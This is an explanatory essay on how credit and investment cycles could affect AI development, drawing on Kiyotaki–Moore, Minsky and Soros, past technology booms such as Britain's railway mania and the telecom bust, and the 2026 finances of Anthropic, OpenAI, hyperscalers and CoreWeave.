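Suppose a lender treats chips the same way. A company has chips worth $100 million, which the lender expects to be worth $75 million in a year. At 8 percent interest, the company can borrow up to $69 million. Then a chip maker announces a much better product, and the lender now expects the old chips to be worth $60 million in a year. The limit drops to $56 million, although the old chips run exactly as well as before. Progress in hardware speeds up the research loop, but it can also reduce how much companies can borrow against the chips they bought last year.

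In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, one bad season leaves farmers who have already borrowed to their limit with less money, so they buy less land. They then earn less the next year and buy less again. Other buyers will hold the land the farmers give up only if it becomes cheaper to hold. Everyone can see that the farmers will be short of money for years, so the price falls immediately. This makes the farmers poorer still, and they have to cut back further.

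In the basic model, the effect of expected future weakness on the land price equals the immediate effect divided by the interest rate, which makes it 20 times as large at 5 percent. The future matters this much because land lasts forever. Chips are useful for only a few years, so the effect should be much smaller for them.

Even so, heavy debt can turn a modest fall in price into a large sale. For example, a company might have chips worth $100 million and debts of $80 million, with a lender that allows it to borrow up to 80 percent of the chips' value. If the price of chips falls by 10 percent, its chips are worth $90 million and its borrowing limit drops to $72 million. If it has no other cash, it must sell chips to repay debt. But each sale also reduces the security for the rest of the loan, so to get back to 80 percent it has to sell $40 million worth and keep $50 million. The 10 percent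 fall in price therefore forces it to sell more than two fifths of its chips. A company with the same chips but only $40 million of debt wouldn't have to sell any.

The sale can harm companies that have done nothing wrong. If two neoclouds have pledged the same type of chip as collateral and one sells in a hurry, the other's collateral loses value too, even if its customers are paying on time. In a version of the model with several industries, Kiyotaki and Moore find that this indirect effect is far larger than the original shock when firms are deeply in debt.

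Land is an imperfect comparison for chips because nobody can manufacture more of it. The published version of *Credit Cycles* adds trees, which wear out and which farmers can replace, but they have no resale value. Lenders won't accept trees as security, so farmers have less debt, and the effects of a shock are weaker at first but last longer. An early draft of the paper comes closer to the case of chips, which do have resale value, because an industry produces the asset used as security. That industry rises and falls with the rest of the economy, which makes the swings larger. For AI, the equivalent would be chip factories losing orders just as used chips were losing value.

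These models don't end in collapse. In the published version, the economy eventually returns to where it was, sometimes after several swings. Kiyotaki and Moore compare debts to wolves and landholdings to deer. When there are too many wolves, the deer decline, then the wolves decline too and the deer recover. Similarly, firms can start buying land again once they have paid down their debts.

The amount of land also stays the same. If a hyperscaler buys a bankrupt neocloud's chips, the chips may run for as many hours as before, though perhaps for a different purpose. One company's loop has reversed, but the industry's total compute shrinks only if companies retire compute faster than they install it.

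### Prices that change what they predict

Share prices can push a loop in either direction even when a company has no debt. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, the investor George Soros (2014) argued that markets can affect the earnings that their prices are supposed to reflect. He calls this two-way connection between people's views and the facts "reflexivity". One of his examples is a company that raises its earnings per share by issuing new shares at an inflated price.

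A high share price can help create the growth that seems to justify it. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and earns $100 million, or $1 per share. Investors will pay $50 per share, so it sells 10 million new shares for $500 million and invests the money at a 10 percent return. It now earns $150 million on 110 million shares, or $1.36 per share. If investors had been willing to pay only $5, the same sale would have raised $50 million, and earnings would have fallen to about 95 cents per share.

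An AI laboratory can sell shares to pay for compute. If investors value it at $400 billion, it can raise $20 billion by selling new shares and give up only about 5 percent of the company. To raise the same amount at half that valuation, it must give up nearly twice as large a share. Otherwise, it must buy less compute. If its next model is weaker as a result, the lower valuation will appear justified.

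Soros separates negative feedback, which brings people's views and the facts closer together, from positive feedback, which drives them apart and can't go on forever. AI funding could work either way, so it isn't necessarily a bubble. If investors are too optimistic but their money buys enough compute to produce the models they hoped for, the facts come to match their views. If valuations keep rising faster than what the models can earn, the gap widens until investors refuse to pay those prices.

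Soros doesn't offer a way to calculate whether a loop will reverse or merely slow. He argues that no theory of human affairs can make predictions as firm as those of physics, because people act on imperfect knowledge. His account therefore has a plausible mechanism but, unlike the formal model of land and credit, no testable threshold.

Contracts between AI companies can give share prices another way to affect sales. For example, if a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends the money on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion more in sales. Investors may take this as a sign of strong demand and bid up its shares, which makes the next such investment easier. If the shares later fell, the chip maker might invest less, the laboratory would order less, and the drop in sales would seem to justify the lower share price.

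The chips in this example are real, and the laboratory may earn a lot from them. But the arrangement is more fragile when more of the money for the next order has to come from the investor. If the investor withdraws, a $10 billion order shrinks to $8 billion when customers can pay for that much, but to $2 billion when that is all they can pay for. Reported sales are the same in both cases, so outsiders can't tell from that figure alone how much of the order depends on the investor.

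### What can stop a decline

When buyers cancel orders, chips and electricity may become cheaper for those who are still buying. Jafari and colleagues include this effect by letting the price of compute rise and fall with the volume of orders. In the worked example, a company that reinvests a fifth of its revenue can buy only 10 of the 25 units of compute it needs each year to replace what wears out. If new compute became 60 percent cheaper, the same money would buy all 25.

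That works only if each unit of compute still earns as much as before. Rivals can buy cheap chips too, and may use them to undercut the company. Cheaper new chips also make old ones worth less as collateral, so a fall in chip prices can ruin a company that has borrowed against its chips, even though it can rescue one that has cash.

Better algorithms help without making new chips cheaper. If they allowed each unit of compute to earn two and a half times as much, the company in the example could again replace everything that wore out. A laboratory keeps its knowledge during a downturn, so the research loop may limit how far the investment loop falls. That limit depends on how much of the gain competition passes on to customers.

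Buyers with cash can stop a wave of forced sales. In the land model, these buyers can hold land without borrowing, and the price falls until they are willing to hold more. In AI, they might be hyperscalers that can buy chips with profits from their other businesses. But a hyperscaler that has also lost faith in AI demand, or that expects chips to be much cheaper next year, may prefer to wait.

Fixed contracts can delay a reversal. A customer who has committed to three years of payments keeps paying through a bad year, so a short pause doesn't immediately reduce revenue. Contracts for new equipment also delay the fall in compute. If a company receives half of its outstanding orders each year, 100 units on order will bring 50 units next year and 25 the year after, even if it orders nothing more. But these orders hurt a company that can no longer pay for them, and a customer's contract doesn't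 protect revenue for long if the customer runs out of money.

Governments can replace some of the missing money. In a fuller version of Minsky's theory, total profits equal investment plus the government deficit. If private investment falls by $50 billion and the deficit rises by the same amount, total profits don't change. Governments can also lend to firms that can't renew their loans elsewhere. Minsky thought such support had made a repeat of the collapse of 1929 to 1933 much less likely, but risked more inflation. Government support helps the economy as a whole, but an AI company benefits only if some of the money reaches it.

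A government could also buy compute or AI services directly, perhaps for national security. In the worked example, a company that reinvests a fifth of its revenue and has stalled at a revenue of 100 needs 15 a year from other sources to stay there. The government would have to provide this every year, because outside investors never return to a company that isn't growing. A single payment of a little over 40 would instead raise the company's growth above 25 percent, after which outside investors would take over the funding. Real investors may be harder to persuade, since they could see that the government had paid for the growth.

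## Did earlier technology booms reverse, and what survived them?

Funders cut back sharply after four earlier technology booms, but people went on using much of what the booms had produced. Britain's railway network kept growing after investment had fallen by more than three quarters, and the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s outlasted many of the companies that laid it. The two "AI winters", when funders lost interest in AI research, are harder to judge because historians have better figures for how much people wrote about AI in those years than for how much they spent on it. The first winter may have affected only a few laboratories.

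### Britain's railway mania of the 1840s

The railway mania began after two good harvests, when British government bonds paid about 3 percent a year and a few established railways earned 10 percent. Lines financed in an earlier mania, in the 1830s, had turned out well. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in service in 1843. Parliament, which had to approve each new line, authorised another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

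*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives yearly figures for British railway investment that later scholars pieced together. Investment peaked at £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3 percent of GDP. Nearly all of it came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investors paid a small part of a share's price at first and the rest in instalments as construction went on.

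These shareholders were the outside support that failed. Railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64 percent by October 1849. Construction spending still rose for two years after the peak in share prices, and it remained high in 1850. By then the companies had spent so much on unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. New approvals fell to 8 miles in 1850. By 1852 investment was 78 percent below its peak, and it stayed near that level until at least 1860.

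| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles in service | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Although investment fell, the miles of railway in service rose every year, and total revenue rose every year except 1858. The network's growth slowed sharply, from 1,400 new miles in 1848 to 269 in 1851. Parliament had authorised almost 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, and by 1852 the companies had built a little over half that many.

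Passengers and shippers got a rail network three times as long as in 1845, but many of its investors lost heavily. Odlyzko estimates that construction cost about 50 percent more than the companies had projected and that revenue fell 30 to 40 percent short of their projections.

### Telecoms and dot-coms, 2000 to 2002

American telecom companies also built far ahead of demand because they expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. Publicly listed ones raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, reports that the industry laid about 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable and that 85 to 95 percent of it carried no data at the peak. Another common estimate is that companies were using only 2.7 percent of fibre lines in 2002.

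Many of the operators had borrowed heavily against revenue they expected but did not get. Shareholders and lenders then withdrew, and companies including WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002.

That measures investors' losses, and construction need not have fallen by the same proportion. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, writes in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026) that telecom spending collapsed after 2000 and tipped the economy into the mildest recession since the Second World War. According to Goswami, the spare fibre took about a decade to absorb, but by 2003 it had made bandwidth so cheap that new companies could build businesses that would have been too expensive before.

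### Did AI funding collapse in the 1970s?

In the 1960s, AI research depended on very few funders. The US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on it than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, whose laboratories faced no competitive review and did not have to deliver specified results. Researchers kept this support partly by making ambitious promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation.

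Two funders became stricter at about the same time. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, and in 1973 it published his very pessimistic report. The government then ended support for the field at most British universities. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA from funding work that had no direct military use.

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual account that AI then went through a winter from about 1974 to 1980. He found that the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. Haigh thinks that the elite laboratories suffered most, and that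 their researchers' later memoirs and speeches shaped how people remember the decade.

Membership shows how many people were interested, but a growing field can still have less money per researcher, so Haigh's evidence doesn't rule out a fall in total funding. It counts against the idea that the cuts set off a wider decline, because new people kept joining. The next boom also built on work from the 1970s. Stanford researchers developed Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections using rules from medical experts, and then reused its reasoning engine for other subjects.

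### Expert systems and Lisp machines after 1987

Programs like Mycin became known as expert systems, and in the early 1980s companies hoped to use them in place of scarce specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for customers of the manufacturer DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Much of the remaining enthusiasm came from governments. Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme, and American researchers warned that the United States would fall behind. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI and advanced computer hardware. Start-ups sold software for building expert systems. Two MIT spin-offs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (Phillips, 1999, *If It Works, It's Not AI*), sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp,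 then the main AI programming language.

In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the AI boom, which he thought unlikely. Strategic Computing would fail, Japan would give up, the start-ups would go under, large companies would lose interest, and eventually nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts that it happened much as McDermott had described.

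At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, and later moved its computing research towards numerical supercomputers. Lisp Machines Inc. also went bankrupt in 1987. Customers were finding that expert systems, which were meant to replace experts, needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

In a reversal, one withdrawal causes the next. That is hard to establish here, because DARPA and the customers lost interest at about the same time but for different reasons. The lack of customers may have mattered more than DARPA's withdrawal. Relational databases came out of universities and company laboratories in the same period and also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, but companies could use them without a team of specialists. Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's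 most successful businesses.

Haigh describes the following period as a two-decade slump. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Both measures exaggerate the decline in research, because people kept working on AI under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". The slump may have been largely American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

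Some of DARPA's projects stayed useful after the bust. Its speech recognition work had gone well, and vehicle research it funded at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars. Lisp machines did not last as well. Manufacturers had built only about 7,000 by 1988, and cheaper general-purpose workstations could soon do the same work. Lisp machines are the closest historical equivalent to today's AI chips, which are also expensive, specialised and quickly outdated.

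### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

Published estimates of investment as a share of GDP can disagree widely despite their precision. Tunguz (2025), an investor, puts the peak of American railroad building at 6.0 percent of GDP, while Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, puts it at 2.2 percent. Whether AI investment appears larger or smaller than railroad investment can therefore depend entirely on which railroad figure is used. The telecom estimates agree much more closely.

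| Boom | Investment as a share of GDP | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| American railroads at their peak | 2.2% or 6.0% | Parekh; Tunguz |
| American telecoms, 2000 | 1.1% to 1.2% | Parekh; Slok; Tunguz |
| Hyperscalers, 2025 | 1.4% | Slok |
| Hyperscalers, each year from 2027 to 2029 (forecast) | about 3% | Slok |

The hyperscaler rows come from the companies' capital spending and analysts' forecasts of it. That spending includes data centres abroad and some that have little to do with AI. In its estimate of data-centre investment, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of such spending is in the United States. Applying that share to Slok's number for 2025 gives about 1 percent of American GDP, a little below the telecom peak. Apricitas reaches a higher figure, roughly 3.5 percent, by including all American investment in data centres, computers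 and software, whether for AI or not.

Total investment over several years may be a better comparison than the peak. Odlyzko estimates that total investment in the 1840s railway mania was 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP. If the forecasts are right, hyperscalers will spend about 9 percent of a year's GDP between 2027 and 2029 alone.

There is no consistent figure for how much of each boom was financed by debt. British railways relied mostly on shareholders, though some established lines also borrowed at high rates. Telecom operators borrowed much more. Bank of America Institute's *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026) puts net borrowing by all American businesses at about 2 to 4 percent of GDP during the booms of the 1980s and 1995 to 2000. Governments provided much of the money for AI research before the AI winters, and that money never had to be repaid. A boom can therefore end without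 much debt, although debt leads to the forced sales that Minsky described.

The largest hyperscalers started this boom with profitable businesses and paid for most of their early data centres out of earnings. CreditSights analysts, cited by Goswami, projected that capital spending in 2025 and 2026 would take up 94 percent of the cash left after dividends and share buybacks. After that, most growth would need outside funding.

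As with AI today, revenue was small compared with investment at the peak of the 1840s railway boom. In 1847 British railways took in 19 pence for every pound they invested. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, or about 6 cents for each dollar of the $318 billion that the research firm IDC estimated the world spent on AI infrastructure that year. By August 2026 Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year, according to one source cited by Reuters, and OpenAI more than $40 billion, according to The Business Times. Their combined revenue was about 14 cents for each dollar of the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

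The ratio is rough because it compares two companies' revenue with four other companies' spending. The growth rates differ much more. Railway revenue rose 12 percent in 1847, while OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled in 2025. If AI revenue keeps growing anywhere near that fast, a gap between revenue and spending like the one that ruined railway investors could close in a few years.

### Track, fibre and chips

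The 1840s network kept growing on a much smaller budget because track lasts for decades. If the network had instead lost 25 percent of its value each year, like the compute in the earlier worked example, the same yearly spending since 1830 would have brought the railways' capital to a peak of about £97 million in 1849. It would then have fallen by a third, to £65 million, by 1852, and to less than half its peak by 1859.

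But a chip that loses value because newer models come out still runs as fast as before, so computing power falls by less than value does. If each pound in the example bought at least 16 percent more computing power every year, and old chips sold for what their computing power was worth, total computing power would never have shrunk. Some chips would break, though, and owners would have to earn enough from the old ones to cover the electricity for running them.

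Other parts of a data centre last longer. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "When it all comes crashing down", Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects new long-distance transmission lines to be useful in a wide range of circumstances. But he thinks much of the local electricity equipment would probably be unnecessary if data centres closed.

### Booms that looked similar and paid off

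These four cases were chosen partly because they ended badly, so they can show how a boom unwinds but not how likely a boom is to unwind. The British railway mania of the 1830s is a useful comparison, with investment peaking at £11 million, or 2 percent of GDP, in 1839 and falling by more than half by 1843. Many sensible people had criticised the projects, which promoters justified by citing the short record of a few early lines. But by the mid-1840s the new railways were doing well, and investors concluded that the crash had come too early.

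That success helped mislead investors in the 1840s, who took falling share prices for another temporary setback. Odlyzko argues that the second mania was still detectable, because by mid-1846 anyone could have added up the planned lines and seen that there would not be enough traffic to pay for them all. A similar calculation for AI would require reliably forecasting how much AI work customers will pay for, which is much harder than forecasting railway traffic.

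### What would an AI bust leave behind?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in The Free Press that one or more of the large AI companies could go bankrupt, but the foundation on which people build AI models would continue to exist and grow. Amazon, eBay and Google all grew after the dot-com crash. The railway figures are stronger evidence for his view because they cover the whole industry, including its failures. Many businesses also already use AI. Goswami cites a McKinsey survey in which 78 percent of enterprises used it for at least one part of their business in 2025.

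Survival is a low standard, however, because investment in a technology that survives may take many years to recover. British railways survived and grew, but investment in them had still not recovered 13 years after the peak. Cowen could be right about the technology, and a laboratory that needed a much larger computer every year could still go a decade without getting one.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, gives the main reason to expect an AI bust to leave less of use behind than the telecom bust did, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also describes it. Cheap fibre let newcomers build new businesses after 2002, and it stayed useful for decades. A newcomer who bought three-year-old AI chips at a fire sale would compete with large companies that could afford the latest ones, and heavy use would already have worn the old chips down. This argument is strong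 for competition at the frontier but weaker for a hospital or a university that only wants to run an existing model cheaply.

A bust could also damage research. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* draws the lesson from the expert-systems bust that such episodes affect research funding and trends as well as commercial investment. AI was especially exposed because its growth had depended largely on public money, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records. Companies now pay for much more of the research, so a commercial bust could hurt research more directly than in 1987.

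It is harder to show that the winters delayed the methods behind today's AI. Those methods use neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by experts. Most AI researchers had given up on neural networks before the expert-systems boom, and a leading textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. The money in the boom therefore went to a different approach, and neural networks had little funding to lose in the bust. A few researchers worked on them through the slump, using computers that an ordinary university department could afford.

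## Who pays for AI development in 2026, and what happened when lenders grew cautious?

Customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs in 2026 but less than half of OpenAI's, and many of the companies building data centres for them depended on loans. In October lenders grew cautious and began charging the weakest borrowers much more, while most of the largest cloud companies could still borrow on only slightly worse terms. AI shares and bonds fell sharply, and chip rental prices did the same a little later. By early December there was no sign that the industry as a whole was spending less or running fewer chips.

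### Which revenue figure?

Headlines often mix booked revenue with run rates. Booked revenue is what a company earned in a completed period. A run rate is revenue from a recent period, often a single month, scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue for the past twelve months.

OpenAI's reported revenue is well below its reported run rate. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relays reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and expects $35 billion for the whole year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had given investors a run rate of $50 billion in October and a projection of $70 billion for December.

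| OpenAI's revenue | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Expected for all of 2026 | $35 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion |
| Run rate in October 2026 | $50 billion |
| Projected run rate at the end of 2026 | $70 billion |
| Forecast for all of 2027 | $105 billion |

These figures don't contradict each other, but using the $70 billion instead of the $35 billion doubles the share of this year's spending that OpenAI appears to cover. All the figures are second-hand, because OpenAI is a private company and reporters got them from investors and other people who knew its finances.

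Anthropic's figures are firmer up to June 2026 because they come from the S-1 it published on 26 October, the prospectus a company must file with the US market regulator before selling shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue figure, $16.8 billion, comes from press reports. Four times that is about $67 billion, barely more than the $65 billion run rate that a source had given Reuters for the end of July. Either Anthropic's revenue grew little in August and September, or the July figure was too high.

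### Anthropic's customers pay for its research

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the S-1 how Anthropic used that compute.

| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $2.4 billion | 27% |
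| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.9 billion | 66% |

Paying customers used little more than a quarter of Anthropic's compute, partly because the company didn't have enough compute to meet demand. After the cost of serving customers, fees to sales partners and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or almost $11 billion. This more than covered the compute it used in research, so customers were financing the research loop as well as their own use of Claude. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement) as the company's core business plan.

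Staff and other costs still left Anthropic with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, although it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money with notes and similar instruments that investors can swap for shares. As its shares rose in value, so did these instruments, and under accounting rules, the company had to record the increase as a loss.

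By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held almost $132 billion of it, so it had used less than $10 billion of outside money since its founding. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

But Anthropic can't yet pay for its next round of investment from revenue. Its agreements for future compute total roughly $800 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest by stated value will cost an average of about $103 billion a year. The Indian Express calculates in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) that compute took 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. To pay for those five agreements at the same ratio, Anthropic would need about $187 billion in revenue a year, nearly three times its third-quarter pace.

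How soon Anthropic could reach the required revenue depends on whether its growth keeps slowing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, so quarterly growth fell from about 147 percent to 45 percent. At 45 percent a quarter, Anthropic would reach the required level in about eight months. At 15 percent, it would take almost two years. The company has some time, because payments under the agreements start gradually as suppliers deliver the capacity.

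Anthropic can get out of some of these agreements more easily than others. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion over the coming years, even if it doesn't use the capacity. But it can cancel its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI could then lose Anthropic's business if demand for Claude disappointed.

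### OpenAI still needs investors

OpenAI expects its cash spending to exceed its cash income by $45 billion in 2026 and by $40 billion in 2027. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported these figures on 1 December, citing people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

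If revenue roughly equals the cash customers pay, OpenAI is spending about $80 billion this year, and customers are providing $35 billion of it, or 44 percent. Under OpenAI's own forecast, that share would rise to 72 percent in 2027, on revenue of $105 billion. Most of the increase depends on revenue tripling, because the projected cash burn hardly falls.

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn have a poor record. In February it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, and within ten months that forecast was off by $20 billion. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, which would last through 2027 without new money if the new forecast holds. But in July, before the latest increase, OpenAI projected in a company presentation a total shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, so it will eventually have to raise much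 more.

In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.8 billion. Both losses include pay in shares, which costs no cash. That probably explains why Bloomberg reported a positive adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for Anthropic in the same quarter.

### Cloud companies and chip makers

By 2026 some cloud companies were spending more cash than they took in. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that a handful of hyperscalers expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. They had also sold $279 billion of bonds by early December, more than two and a half times their total for 2025.

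Microsoft was an exception. It made capital expenditures of $45 billion in the September quarter and still had cash left over. Alphabet's cash flow was negative and sinking further. For Meta, the rating agency S&P Global predicted a yearly shortfall throughout the next three years:

| Meta, S&P forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | $140 billion | more than $225 billion | $252 billion |
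| Free operating cash flow | −$22 billion | −$71 billion | −$39 billion |

Meta earns a lot from advertising and could end these shortfalls by building less. S&P was concerned that Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to earn back what it spends, because those rivals rent out their data centres to AI laboratories and other businesses, while Meta mostly keeps its own for itself.

Neoclouds have no older business to draw on. In a Barron's article republished by Mint, Adam Levine describes their business model as successive rounds of fundraising, mostly debt. CoreWeave, the best known, owed about $50 billion in October. It has large contracts with Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, so part of its rent comes from OpenAI, which is itself spending investors' money.

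Chip makers sell to all of these companies and could pay for their own growth. In October, SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, reported earnings far above forecasts. But chip makers' sales would drop if their customers stopped investing, so the chip makers have a reason to help those customers pay.

### When a supplier finances its customer

Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon's cloud business at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon builds data centres to meet this demand and fills some of them with its own Trainium chips. It records Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue, so some of the money it invested can come back as sales.

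That needn't be a problem. The $110 billion averages $11 billion a year, about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic could cover this with revenue from its own customers, even if Amazon had never invested.

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. A tractor maker, for example, may let a farmer pay over five years because the tractor will help grow the crops that pay for it. Similarly, Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, leases equipment to Anthropic for five years, for about $161 billion in rent. That averages $32 billion a year, almost half of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace, so the arrangement is safe only if Anthropic keeps growing. Broadcom has also committed to bear losses on the leases if Anthropic can't pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that having one company as both supplier and lessor creates "potential conflicts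 of interest that are difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Vendor credit hides weak demand when the customer has nobody to sell to. If farmers couldn't sell their crops, a tractor maker could keep its sales up for a while by lending to more and more farmers, and its accounts would look healthy until the first loans failed. In AI, the longest such chain runs through the neoclouds. Nvidia backs CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips with loans secured by those chips and rents them to customers including OpenAI. OpenAI pays partly with its customers' money and partly with its investors', so part of the demand depends on investors.

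Chip rental prices are a better measure of demand than sales figures, because they should fall if too few people want to use the chips companies have bought.

### Can revenue catch up with the data centres?

The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments. It expects businesses and consumers to spend at most $3.6 trillion on AI, 42 percent of that amount.

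The gap is easier to judge as a difference in growth rates. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI services in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of about $236 billion a year, compared with $33 billion in all of 2025. If revenue starts at that pace in 2026 and grows by the same percentage each year, it must grow 58 percent a year to total $3.6 trillion from 2026 through 2030. To total $8.5 trillion, it must grow 110 percent a year and reach $4.6 trillion in 2030 alone. Menlo and Gartner don't measure quite the same thing, and data-centre owners receive only part of what businesses spend, so the true requirement is probably higher.

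The best reply to Gartner is that growth of 110 percent looks modest beside the past year's sevenfold increase, but a sevenfold increase is much easier from $33 billion than from $236 billion. It also matters whether customers are getting anything for their money. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, had an incentive to defend AI spending because his company sells AI chips, but he said in October that most companies could not find any return on their investment in AI and that "people are just wasting money".

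The economist Servaas Storm went further in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), arguing that building more data centres brought rapidly diminishing returns and that the industry was a speculative bubble about to burst. The first claim has held up poorly, since capability scores have kept rising and the leading laboratories' revenue has grown much faster than sceptics expected. The second could be true even if the first is false, because AI can improve quickly and earn a lot of money while companies still spend more on data centres than customers will ever pay back.

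In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, pointed out that AI companies were shifting from cash flow to debt to fund the boom. Private lenders were charging these companies about as much as they charged other borrowers, while shareholders were pricing in exceptional profits. The economists concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits.

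### October: CoreWeave's bonds and a rush for money

The first signs of caution came before October and were ambiguous. An estimate in KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report, put direct lending by private funds at about $50 billion in the third quarter, 28 percent less than a year earlier. The figure covers loans to companies of all kinds. The funds weren't short of money, since they had raised 35 percent more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. They were also losing business to banks, which refinanced some of their loans. AI companies kept borrowing through the summer, and three of the largest neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, raised money in August and September.

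CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent, and in the week of 12 October their yield reached 15 percent. Yields rise when bond prices fall. A bond that will pay $110 in a year yields 10 percent to someone who buys it for $100, but 15 percent to someone who buys it for $95.65. The interest CoreWeave owes on these bonds doesn't change, and it has to pay the higher rate only when it borrows again.

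Insurance against a CoreWeave default also became very expensive. Insuring $10 million of debt cost about $1.2 million a year, or 12 percent (1,200 basis points). Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40 percent of their money after a default, that price corresponds to roughly a one in five chance of default each year. Investors probably thought the chance was lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking the risk.

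Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, described CoreWeave as an early warning sign for the wider AI trade. Little had changed about its chips or contracts that week. Larry Holzenthaler, a bond investor quoted in CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*, thought the market was overreacting after a period of too much optimism. The risks already existed in June, including heavy debt and chips that might be out of date before the data centres opened, but investors had overlooked or downplayed them. Rising inflation had meanwhile made all borrowing more expensive. CoreWeave's shares fell 15 percent in four days, even after Nvidia publicly supported the company.

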